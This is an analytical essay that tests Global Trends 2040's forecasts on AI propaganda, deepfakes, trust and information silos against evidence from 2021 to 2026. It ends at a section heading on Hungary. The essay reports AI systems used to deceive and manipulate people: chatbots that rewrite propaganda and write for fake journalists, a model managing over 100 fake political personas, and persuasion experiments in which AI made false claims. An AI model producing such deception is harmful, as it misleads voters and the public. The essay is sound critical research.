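# The Global Trends 2040 forecast on AI disinformation and a fragmented information environment, judged against the evidence to 2026

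## What the 2021 report said, and how to turn it into testable claims

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) is a public assessment of the forces likely to shape the world up to 2040. The Council supplies long-term strategic analysis to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence community. Its Strategic Futures Group wrote the report, the seventh in a series published every four years since 1997. Most of the text concerns population, climate, economics and the rivalry between the United States and China, but several passages deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and information. *Global Trends 2040* forecast that propaganda would improve and that fabricated media might destabilise whole societies, and it described people drifting into separate worlds of belief. It was written more than a year before generative AI tools reached the public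 in 2022, so its forecasts can be checked against what has happened since.

### How the Council built its forecast

The National Intelligence Council wrote *Global Trends 2040* for policymakers at the start of a new administration. The report is dated March 2021, and *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*, in World Politics Review, gives the public release date as 8 April, eleven weeks into Joe Biden's presidency. The Council began by reviewing earlier editions, then commissioned research and consulted widely, including with academics, high school students in Washington and civil society groups in Africa. In its *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*, it thanks contractors such as SAIC and Leidos for running simulations and scenario exercises, and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings for research.

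*Global Trends 2040* has three parts. "Structural forces" covers demographics, environment, economics and technology, which the National Intelligence Council thought it could project with reasonable confidence. "Emerging dynamics" follows those forces into societies, states and the international system. The Council said it was less certain here, because so much depends on human choices. The last part presents five scenarios for 2040, ranging from a revival of democracy to a world of closed blocs. Most of what the Council wrote about AI and information is in "Emerging dynamics", but the boldest statement, on fabricated media, is in the *Technology* chapter. That chapter opens with a warning that timelines are uncertain and that the links between a technology and its wider effects can be indirect.

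The foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* says that the goal is "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040". It adds that the report is more speculative than most intelligence assessments and does not represent the coordinated view of the intelligence community. This disclaimer makes most sense as a statement about the scenarios and the overall picture of 2040, since applying it to every claim would make the whole report untestable. A statement that an outcome is "likely" is still a forecast. The Council itself compared earlier editions with what happened, noting in the pages on COVID-19 that they had foreseen new diseases, and even imagined a pandemic, but had lacked a full picture of how disruptive one could be. CBS News also treated the report as a forecast. Its article *World will face "more intense and cascading global challenges"* described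 what the authors "predict", and quoted in full the sentences on synthetic media and information silos that appear below as claims 4 and 6.

### The seven claims

The numbering is not the Council's. Claims 1 to 3 all come from one box on page 97, headed "AI-Powered Propaganda".

Claim 1 concerns the use of new technology in influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shape what a population believes or does. The National Intelligence Council wrote that governments and other groups alike "almost certainly will be able to use these tools to influence populations". It called countries including China and Russia "likely" to apply new technology to make their campaigns "more agile, difficult to detect, and harder to combat". AI is in the heading of the box, but "these tools" refers back to digital connectivity, immersive technology and online marketing techniques,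 so the most confident sentence in the box is not strictly about AI. That sentence is also ambiguous, because "able to use these tools to influence" can mean able to try, which was plainly true already in 2021, or able to change minds, which can only be tested with evidence of persuasion. The sentence about China and Russia covers only what governments would attempt, not whether they would succeed.

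Claim 2 is about tailoring messages. The Council said governments and others were already increasingly able to microtarget, which means using data about small groups or individuals to tailor messages to them. It forecast that propagandists "could" use AI, among other means, to tailor what they send to a mass public, predict how people will respond and "adapt messaging in near real time". The response to each round of messages would then shape the next.

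Claim 3 concerns the sale of disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. The Council wrote that where there is no meaningful regulation, public relations firms and political consultants "can offer disinformation as a regular service", leading to growing distrust of political institutions. Evidence from a country with strict, effective rules therefore does not test the claim.

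Claim 4 is that real-time synthetic media could destabilise societies. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is the kind that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. On page 63, the National Intelligence Council wrote that real-time synthetic media "could further distort truth and reality", destabilising societies "at a scale and speed that dwarfs current disinformation challenges". On page 65, it wrote that deepfakes could inflame the social tensions that arise when people adopt technology faster than ethics and regulation can follow. Global Trends 2040 is more certain about the supply of deepfakes than about their effects, stating on page 59 that many companies and organisations "will" have them at hand for tailored marketing or to advance a narrative.

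Claim 5, on pages 71 to 73, is that advances in AI, along with faster networks and wider internet access, "could further diminish public trust" as people struggle to tell what is real from rumour or manipulation. The Council treated this confusion as a minor cause of distrust and attributed it mainly to slow growth, inequality, corruption and governments that fail to perform. A fall in trust after 2021 would therefore be consistent with the chapter but would not show that AI contributed to it.

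Claim 6 concerns information silos, settings in which people get information mainly from others who share their views. On page 2 the National Intelligence Council wrote that people are "likely to gravitate to information silos". It reasoned on pages 74 and 75 that social media platforms amplify a natural tendency to associate with like-minded people, and that those who face more information than they can handle use ethnicity, religion or nationality as a filter. It also forecast that publics "increasingly will depend on their favorite gatekeepers", meaning news outlets, platforms and trusted authorities, to sort truth from fiction. Finally, it said that flagging or removing false claims is "unlikely to be effective" in changing beliefs bound up with a person's identity, because the need to belong tends to outweigh the wish to be right. This last part covers only identity-bound beliefs, so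 an experiment in which fact-checks correct people's view of some neutral matter would not count against it.

Claim 7, on pages 83 and 84, is that there is a "high risk" that democratic governance will keep eroding for at least a decade. Disinformation gets one sentence in a long list of causes that includes distrust of established parties, economic dislocation, anxiety about immigration, weak courts, corruption, politically powerful militaries, and Chinese and Russian support for illiberal regimes. The Council added that the decline was not inevitable and might be a temporary downturn in a long cycle.

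### What the probability words are worth

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for intelligence analysts' writing, ties words such as "likely" to percentages. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. "Could", "may" and "can" are not on the scale. It is unclear whether *Global Trends 2040* follows it. In the foreword, the National Intelligence Council promised arguments "appropriately caveated" but gave no percentages, and the table of contents lists no key to the words. Applying the directive's percentages to the report is reasonable, but it assumes that the report used the words in the same way.

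Once a forecast has a percentage, we can calculate its Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

If "likely" is read as 67.5 per cent, the middle of its band, the forecast scores (0.675 − 1)², or 0.106, when the event happens and 0.675², or 0.456, when it does not. A forecaster who says "likely" about everything needs more than about 59 per cent of the events to happen to beat someone who always says 50 per cent, so a single hit is very little evidence of skill. "Almost certainly", read as 97 per cent, is much riskier, because a hit scores 0.0009 and a miss scores 0.941.

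Only claims 1 and 6 use words from the scale. "High risk" in claim 7 suggests a probability above 50%, but the directive assigns it no number. Claims 2 to 5 say only that something "could" or "can" happen, so they give no probability to score. Even if synthetic media never destabilise a country, the claim that they could will still have been true in 2021. Evidence can show whether the events in those four claims happened, but not whether the Council forecast them well.

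The report's wording also becomes less certain as it moves from tools to consequences. The Council was nearly certain that propagandists would have the tools and thought it likely that governments would use them. It said only that damage to trust and stability "could" follow, and gave no probability for this alarming part of the forecast.

By December 2026, fewer than six of the forecast's roughly twenty years have passed. A development forecast as "likely" by 2040 can happen early, but its absence can't count as a failure until then, so any interim score is biased in the forecaster's favor. Claim 7 has the earliest date, 2031, because it covers "at least the next decade."

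### Indicators and baselines

Each claim has to be judged by what has changed since early 2021, because a forecaster deserves little credit for naming a danger that was already widely feared. The word "deepfake" had been in use since 2017, and worry about deepfakes was common by the time the Council wrote. Some of the practices had also begun. In 2019 Facebook banned Archimedes Group, an Israeli company, for running covert political campaigns, and later that year it removed a network of accounts that used AI-generated faces as profile photographs.

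The National Intelligence Council supplied that position itself for several claims. It cited the public relations firm Edelman, which surveys trust in institutions, and Varieties of Democracy, a research project that rates how democratic countries are.

| Claim | Key wording | What to measure | Position by early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | "almost certainly" able; "likely" to apply | Operations that use AI, how hard they are to detect, and whether they persuade | Covert operations common, a few with AI-generated faces |
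| 2. Tailoring | "could" | Whether tailored AI messages persuade better than one good general message; campaigns that adapt automatically | Microtargeting with consumer data already in use |
| 3. Sale | "can", absent regulation | Firms that sell disinformation, and the rules they face | A trade already in existence |
| 4. Destabilisation | "could" | Violence, unrest or overturned elections that investigators trace to synthetic media | Lynchings in India after viral rumours |
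| 5. Trust | "could" | Trust surveys, read beside surveys on telling real from fake | Edelman's gap in trust between the informed and the mass public at 16 points, up from 5 in 2012 |
| 6. Silos | "likely"; "will"; "unlikely" | People's actual news diets; reliance on chosen sources; experiments with corrections | An information environment the Council already called "siloed" |
| 7. Erosion | "high risk" | Democracy indices, and studies that separate disinformation from other causes | 34 per cent of the world's people in countries with declining democracy, 4 per cent in countries becoming more democratic |

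The baseline for claim 4 is demanding. The Council described how rumours in India that Muslims had slaughtered cows or possessed beef spread over social media and messaging apps and led to lynchings. It took only ordinary falsehoods passed on by ordinary users. Synthetic media would have to do far more harm than that to "dwarf" the disinformation of 2021, and a few embarrassing fakes would fall far short.

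Claim 5 has a different difficulty, which is that trust in government fluctuates. In eleven countries that Edelman followed through the pandemic, it rose by an average of 6 percentage points between January and May 2020, then fell by 5 points by January 2021. The Council blamed the fall on governments' failure to contain the virus. Because trust can move that far within a year for reasons unrelated to AI, a later shift of a few points cannot be attributed to AI without separate evidence.

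The Council gave no figure for claim 6. It described silos as both already present and still to come, so only measurements showing an increase would support the forecast.

### The contrary path

In one of the five scenarios, "Renaissance of Democracies" (pages 110 and 111), the National Intelligence Council instead imagined democratic societies becoming more resilient to disinformation. Cooperation on research after the COVID-19 vaccines brings a decade of breakthroughs and an economic boom. Democratic governments spend the proceeds on better services and on fighting corruption, and public trust returns. The resilience comes from public education and from new technologies that quickly identify and debunk false information. By the mid-2030s the democracies are setting international standards to limit disinformation and other harms of technology. Russia and China still invest in disinformation,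 but with little success.

This scenario is in tension with claim 6. If flagging false claims seldom changes beliefs that are part of people's identity, it is unclear why faster debunking would help so much. Both could be true if detection tools work mainly on people who have not yet taken a side, or if education helps people before they encounter a falsehood. The Council did not say which it had in mind. In the scenario, though, trust recovers mostly because of growth and honest government, which matches the report's view that trust depends chiefly on fairness and performance.

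That scenario describes resilience. In "A World Adrift", polarised societies shaped by social media sink into deadlock, and in "Separate Silos", information flows inside closed national or regional networks. The report as a whole cannot be wrong, because these outcomes are so varied that some scenario will look accurate in 2040, so the test has to be applied to its individual sentences.

### The end of the series

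In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, moved to abolish the Strategic Futures Group and rejected its draft of the next *Global Trends* report. This was part of a wider plan to cut the size of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the group had neglected its original purpose, and a "deep state" within the intelligence community had used it to push a partisan agenda. The office said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The office quoted no passage from the draft and did not specify which standards it violated, and a forecast can be sound even if it conflicts with a president's priorities.

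Former officials rejected the charge in comments to *The New York Times*, which Straight Arrow News relayed in *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, denied that the reports ever pursued a political agenda, called the attack on the staff offensive, and warned that the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Other former officials thought climate was the real issue, because the report's treatment of it hindered the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without the draft.

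In the same reorganisation, ODNI called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant and moved its core functions to the National Intelligence Council and another part of the organisation. The centre had tracked foreign attempts to sway the American public. ODNI accused it and its predecessors of helping to justify censorship. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, a partner body, had closed earlier in the year. Official findings on foreign influence operations are therefore likely to be scarcer, leaving more of the evidence on claim 1 to come from companies and academics.

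Each edition of *Global Trends* began with a review of the earlier ones, a practice that ends with the series. Reviving the series would be slow. Straight Arrow News pointed out that the staff worked for months under one administration so that the report could appear in the first months of the next, and that a new president who wanted it back would first have to hire a new team.

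## Checking the claims about AI propaganda: who uses it, and whether it persuades

The National Intelligence Council expected propaganda to improve through better data about audiences, including data from the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data). But the cost of producing propaganda fell first. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, came out in August 2022, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT came out that November. Cheap voice cloning followed in 2023, and by 2025 companies were selling video generators that added matching speech. None of these tools needs data about the audience.

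Propagandists mostly took this cheaper route, opening accounts with commercial chatbots and using them to write, translate and do office work. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its campaign around the US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. One person with a language model can now produce that much in a day. But output is a poor guide to influence. The agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still disagree about whether they had any effect.

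### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence on what AI adds to a working propaganda operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence network. Its operators switched to AI around 20 September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the switch as a natural experiment and analysed the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023.

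Before the switch, the operators copied articles, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. Afterwards they took stories mainly from Fox News and Russian state media and used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to rewrite them with a slant. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's comments, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other leftover comments contained importance scores, so the operators probably also used the model to help choose stories.

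Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This is a cautious figure, because Wack and colleagues compared the new output with a busy period that ended two months before the switch, when the site slowed down. They also measured breadth of subject matter using each article's entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i* out of 28. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that a typical article mixed more topics but is only indirect evidence about the range of the whole site.

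Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten published before the switch to AI and ten published after. Both sets raised agreement with the article's thesis. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI thus let the operators publish more without a significant loss of persuasiveness. Professional partisan outlets had written the older articles, so the model had matched fairly skilled writers. However, twenty articles are a small sample, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

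None of this measures how many people read the site. The rewritten news probably made DC Weekly look real, so that its operators could plant invented stories there. One of these, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues do not attribute that story to AI.

### Invented reporters and a front think tank

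OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two more recent cases, one Iranian and one Russian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and set up social media accounts in their names. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes how the operators typed their instructions in Persian, hid their location, and had ChatGPT revise articles and write the covering letters to editors.

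The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They placed articles more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one invented reporter, "Ervin B. Hoskins", who had a column in a small Florida newspaper. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, thought AI had helped the articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some material, however, ran in the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

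OpenAI rates how far such campaigns spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means that content stays within one community on one platform. Category 4 means that it has reached media outside social networks, category 5 that prominent people have repeated it, and category 6 that it has provoked a policy response or a call to violence. The articles reached category 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and reached only category 2. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, rated above category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

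The Russian operation reached category 5, the highest OpenAI has recorded for any operation it has disrupted. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. Latin American staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote most of the original material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. In those reports they claimed that in May 2026 they had sent Peruvian schools a forged official email telling them to hold events that referred to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

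So the operation that spread furthest used AI mainly for office work and relied on people for its content. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed since 2024, those that placed material in real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

The category 5 rating may not last. In October 2024 OpenAI gave another Russian operation a category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. Later research, including work by the French government agency VIGINUM, found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The same operation's AI newsreader averaged 105 likes per video on TikTok and about 5,100 views per video on YouTube, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the YouTube videos. OpenAI also warned that the operators in the Peruvian case took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

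Other governments' operators have adopted the same tools. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT in campaigns on American technology policy. In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a fake expert body, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The campaign still had relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

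### What the known cases leave out

All of these operations are known because someone caught them. OpenAI can inspect only its own customers' accounts, and an operator who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers leaves no logs with any company. Operators can also switch companies, as one did after OpenAI banned it, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The known cases therefore probably understate both how common AI propaganda is and how skilled the best operators are. An enormous success is less likely to have gone unnoticed, since a campaign that reaches millions of people tends to attract investigators. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its product did little harm, which makes the independent study of DC Weekly valuable.

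The evidence for the part of claim 1 about detection is mixed. The Iranian reporters lasted more than a year, although one had already surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, similar sites appeared within months, which fits the forecast that campaigns would become harder to combat. But commercial chatbots also expose propagandists in a new way, because the chatbot's owner can read what they type. The Russian operators entered their confidential reports into such a system.

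China and Russia have done what the Council called "likely". Whether AI propaganda persuades people is harder to judge, and experiments are better evidence on that than takedown reports.

### Tailored messages and good general arguments

Claim 2 assumes that a message works better when its author knows the reader. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They collected demographic and political details from 8,587 people. Some then read a message on one of four political issues that GPT-4 had tailored to their details, while others read a GPT-4 message written without them. The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of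 generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky did find a small advantage for political advertisements matched to a reader's personality.

Those were single messages written by older models. In conversation, a model can respond to the objections a person actually raises, so it can tailor its argument without a database of personal information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using personal data or a bigger model, but they also made the models less accurate.

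Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, they had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points among opposing voters. In all three countries, the models relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

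In the most demanding comparison so far, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they paid British participants to chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader about a policy, in some cases one the persuaders had chosen as easy to argue for. They measured how much participants' agreement with the policy changed, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

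| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 |
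| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 12.9 |

Speed and volume explain much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, that number accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. This correlation between group averages does not prove that the claims persuaded people, but the experiment limiting the AI's speed and length points the same way. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

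This evidence counts against the mechanism in claim 2, but not against the broader worry behind it. A propagandist gains more from a model that produces many plausible claims than from personal data on each voter.

### People who can scroll past

Participants in the 2026 study had agreed to take part, and half of their conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, whereas someone who sees a stranger's post on a phone gives it a few seconds. The effects had also mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

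The effect on overall opinion depends heavily on how many people pay attention. If one person in a hundred in a campaign's audience agreed to such a conversation, average opinion across that audience would move by roughly 0.13 points on the day and 0.02 points some months later. A close election could in principle be decided by less than a point, but an operation whose videos get 105 likes reaches far too few people to have that effect.

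There are reasons to take the experiments seriously. A small effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, and the effects of repeated conversations might accumulate. The AI also changed behaviour. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI's advantage over the canvassers was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

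Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without being paid to. Covert operators can't easily influence those conversations, but the companies that build the chatbots can. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to AI suppliers, who decide which positions their models promote.

### The warning about AI swarms

According to Claim 2, propagandists could also adapt their messages in near real time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes a version that would need very few staff. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond. They warn most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by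 what others seem to believe, so thousands of seemingly independent accounts that agree with one another might shift opinion even if no single post is persuasive.

They argue in a policy article that the components of a swarm exist and that someone will combine them, but they do not document a full swarm at work. Anthropic came closest to documenting one in *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025). An operator used its Claude model to manage more than 100 political personas on social media, and the model decided when each should comment, like or share. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The China-linked accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) were less advanced. Their users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and had it do clerical jobs such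 as extracting usernames.

Current agents can readily carry out this kind of automation, so the lack of a documented large swarm is only weak reassurance. It is unknown whether false consensus works on the scale that Schroeder and colleagues fear. The experiments above cannot settle this because they tested one AI talking to one person.

### Influence for sale, and the rules against it

One example for claim 3 is Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm that used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent the people who supposedly posted them. Some of its activity concerned elections in India. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Ben Nimmo, who investigated the case for OpenAI, said that AI helped such operators produce more content and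 translate it, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found no significant gain in audience from the company's services for any of the operations it covered.

Stoic is not the only example. The operator that Anthropic caught appeared to be selling to several clients, and OpenAI thought the Iranian articles looked like a commercial contractor's work, though it could not identify one. Disinformation is therefore for sale, as the Council said it could be. But the trade is older than generative AI, which has made it cheaper, and these cases provide no evidence that such services increase distrust of political institutions, which is the other half of claim 3.

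The condition in claim 3, a lack of meaningful regulation, is mostly met in practice. More than half of US states have laws on political deepfakes, but many only require a label or apply only shortly before an election, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's. California's newer AI Transparency Act makes companies attach data on origin to the images they generate and offer free detection tools, but Ahmed reports that chatbots still failed to spot AI images after it took effect. The European Union goes further. Since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to name their sponsors and has restricted the use of personal data to target them, and since August 2026 its AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules bind campaigns and platforms that operate openly much more than a contractor who hides behind invented reporters. Catching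 such a contractor takes investigators, and the United States now has fewer. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, some months before ODNI moved to break up its own centre. By October 2026, sources in DiMolfetta's (2026) *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* were describing weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners ahead of the midterm elections.

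## Checking the claim of destabilisation: elections and crises from 2023 to 2026

Claim 4 is the National Intelligence Council's warning that real-time synthetic media could destabilise whole societies at a scale and speed far beyond the disinformation of 2021. The Council hardly mentioned elections in that context, but most of the evidence comes from them, because journalists and researchers watch them closely and they produce a result on a fixed date. Elections are only a partial test, since a fake that reduces a party's vote by two points may change who governs without destabilising society, and a society can break down between elections. An election would come close to what the Council described if a fake overturned the result or led the losers to reject it.

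### Three measures that disagree

Counts of incidents give the most alarming picture, but they rise both when people make more fakes and when more people look for them. For the 2024 elections, the magazine WIRED listed 78 uses of AI, while the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that began collecting in September 2023, listed 133. Some trackers also record harm that nobody has measured. The AI-written summary of one incident monitor entry, the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), states that deepfake advertisements "are eroding voter trust", but the existence of the advertisements cannot show that they have this effect.

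AI looks much less alarming when measured as a share of all false content, because older kinds of fake are so common. Researchers use the term "cheap fakes" for real footage that someone has slowed down, cut or passed off as showing a different event. In the News Literacy Project's catalogue of falsehoods about the 2024 US election, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated items by seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. But even a small share could do great damage if it included one convincing fake that reached everybody.

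The effect of a fake on votes matters most to the parties and is the hardest to measure. Ballots are secret, voters see the fake among months of other news and advertising, and nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without it.

### The cases of 2023 and 2024

The most famous case is from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake. The legal ban on campaigning just before the vote made the recording harder to rebut. Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, then won with about 23 per cent to Progressive Slovakia's 18, and commentators abroad began to describe the election as the first that a deepfake had swung.

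The evidence that the recording decided the outcome is thin, and no one has produced data that would settle the dispute. The recording would have had to move about 2.5 per cent of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep twice as many of Progressive Slovakia's supporters at home. The exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia ahead, which some people cited, are not evidence of an effect, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted, and any effect of the recording would already have been in their answers. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), by Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, attributes Slovakia's vulnerability to low trust in institutions, pro-Russian sentiment and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, says only that audio fakes "might have had an impact" in Smer's favour.

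In January 2024 a political consultant used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice in robocalls urging New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at 5,000 to 25,000. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under robocall rules that long predate generative AI.

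Both of these cases became known because they were spectacular. *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024), by Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard, examined what ordinary people receive. The researchers asked several hundred WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh to donate messages from their groups, and studied nearly 1,900 that had gone viral in the second half of 2023. About two dozen, roughly 1 per cent, contained AI-generated material. This is rare evidence from private messaging, which had carried the rumours behind India's lynchings. However, it covers only one state and predates both the 2024 campaign and cheap AI video.

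The broadest review of the period is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each case in WIRED's list, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In many of these, candidates were improving their own material. One candidate in California, who had lost his voice to laryngitis, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish a presenter.

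The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made something equivalent in each case for at most a few hundred dollars. One video on the list used a hired actor and no AI. These findings are good evidence that the deceptions of 2024 did not depend on AI, but weaker evidence about what AI makes possible, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake and prohibitive for ten thousand different ones. The review also leaves out any cases that WIRED missed.

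### Why more fakes might change little

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the modest record of AI disinformation in 2024 to limited demand. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe and accept it with little scrutiny. A false story therefore succeeds mainly among people already on its side, who will accept even a crude edit, while people on the other side reject it however well made it is. In their account, AI increases the supply of fakes, but these compete for the attention of the same partisans, who already have as many as they want. Kapoor and Narayanan add that their argument fits best where the electorate is polarised and the main parties are equally able to reach voters. It fits less well where one side controls most of the media, or where an event is so new that people have not yet taken sides.

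Critics reply that the harm may be slow and cumulative, or of a kind that nobody measures. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford says that Americans are already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI is making this worse. In Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, says he fears that voters will give up and believe nothing. Bode and Groome report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that election officials have a similar worry about trust in the voting process.

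The reply is plausible, but it defends claim 5, the Council's forecast of a gradual loss of belief in everything, which trust surveys can test. Claim 4 was about speed, and if synthetic media harm societies only over many years and too faintly to detect in any one event, they have not destabilised them faster than the rumours of 2021 did.

If the demand argument is right, better technology should not make AI disinformation effective, and Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it to. Two elections in 2026 tested this prediction, because by then video generators were far better and large parties had started to use them openly.

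### Hungary, April 2026

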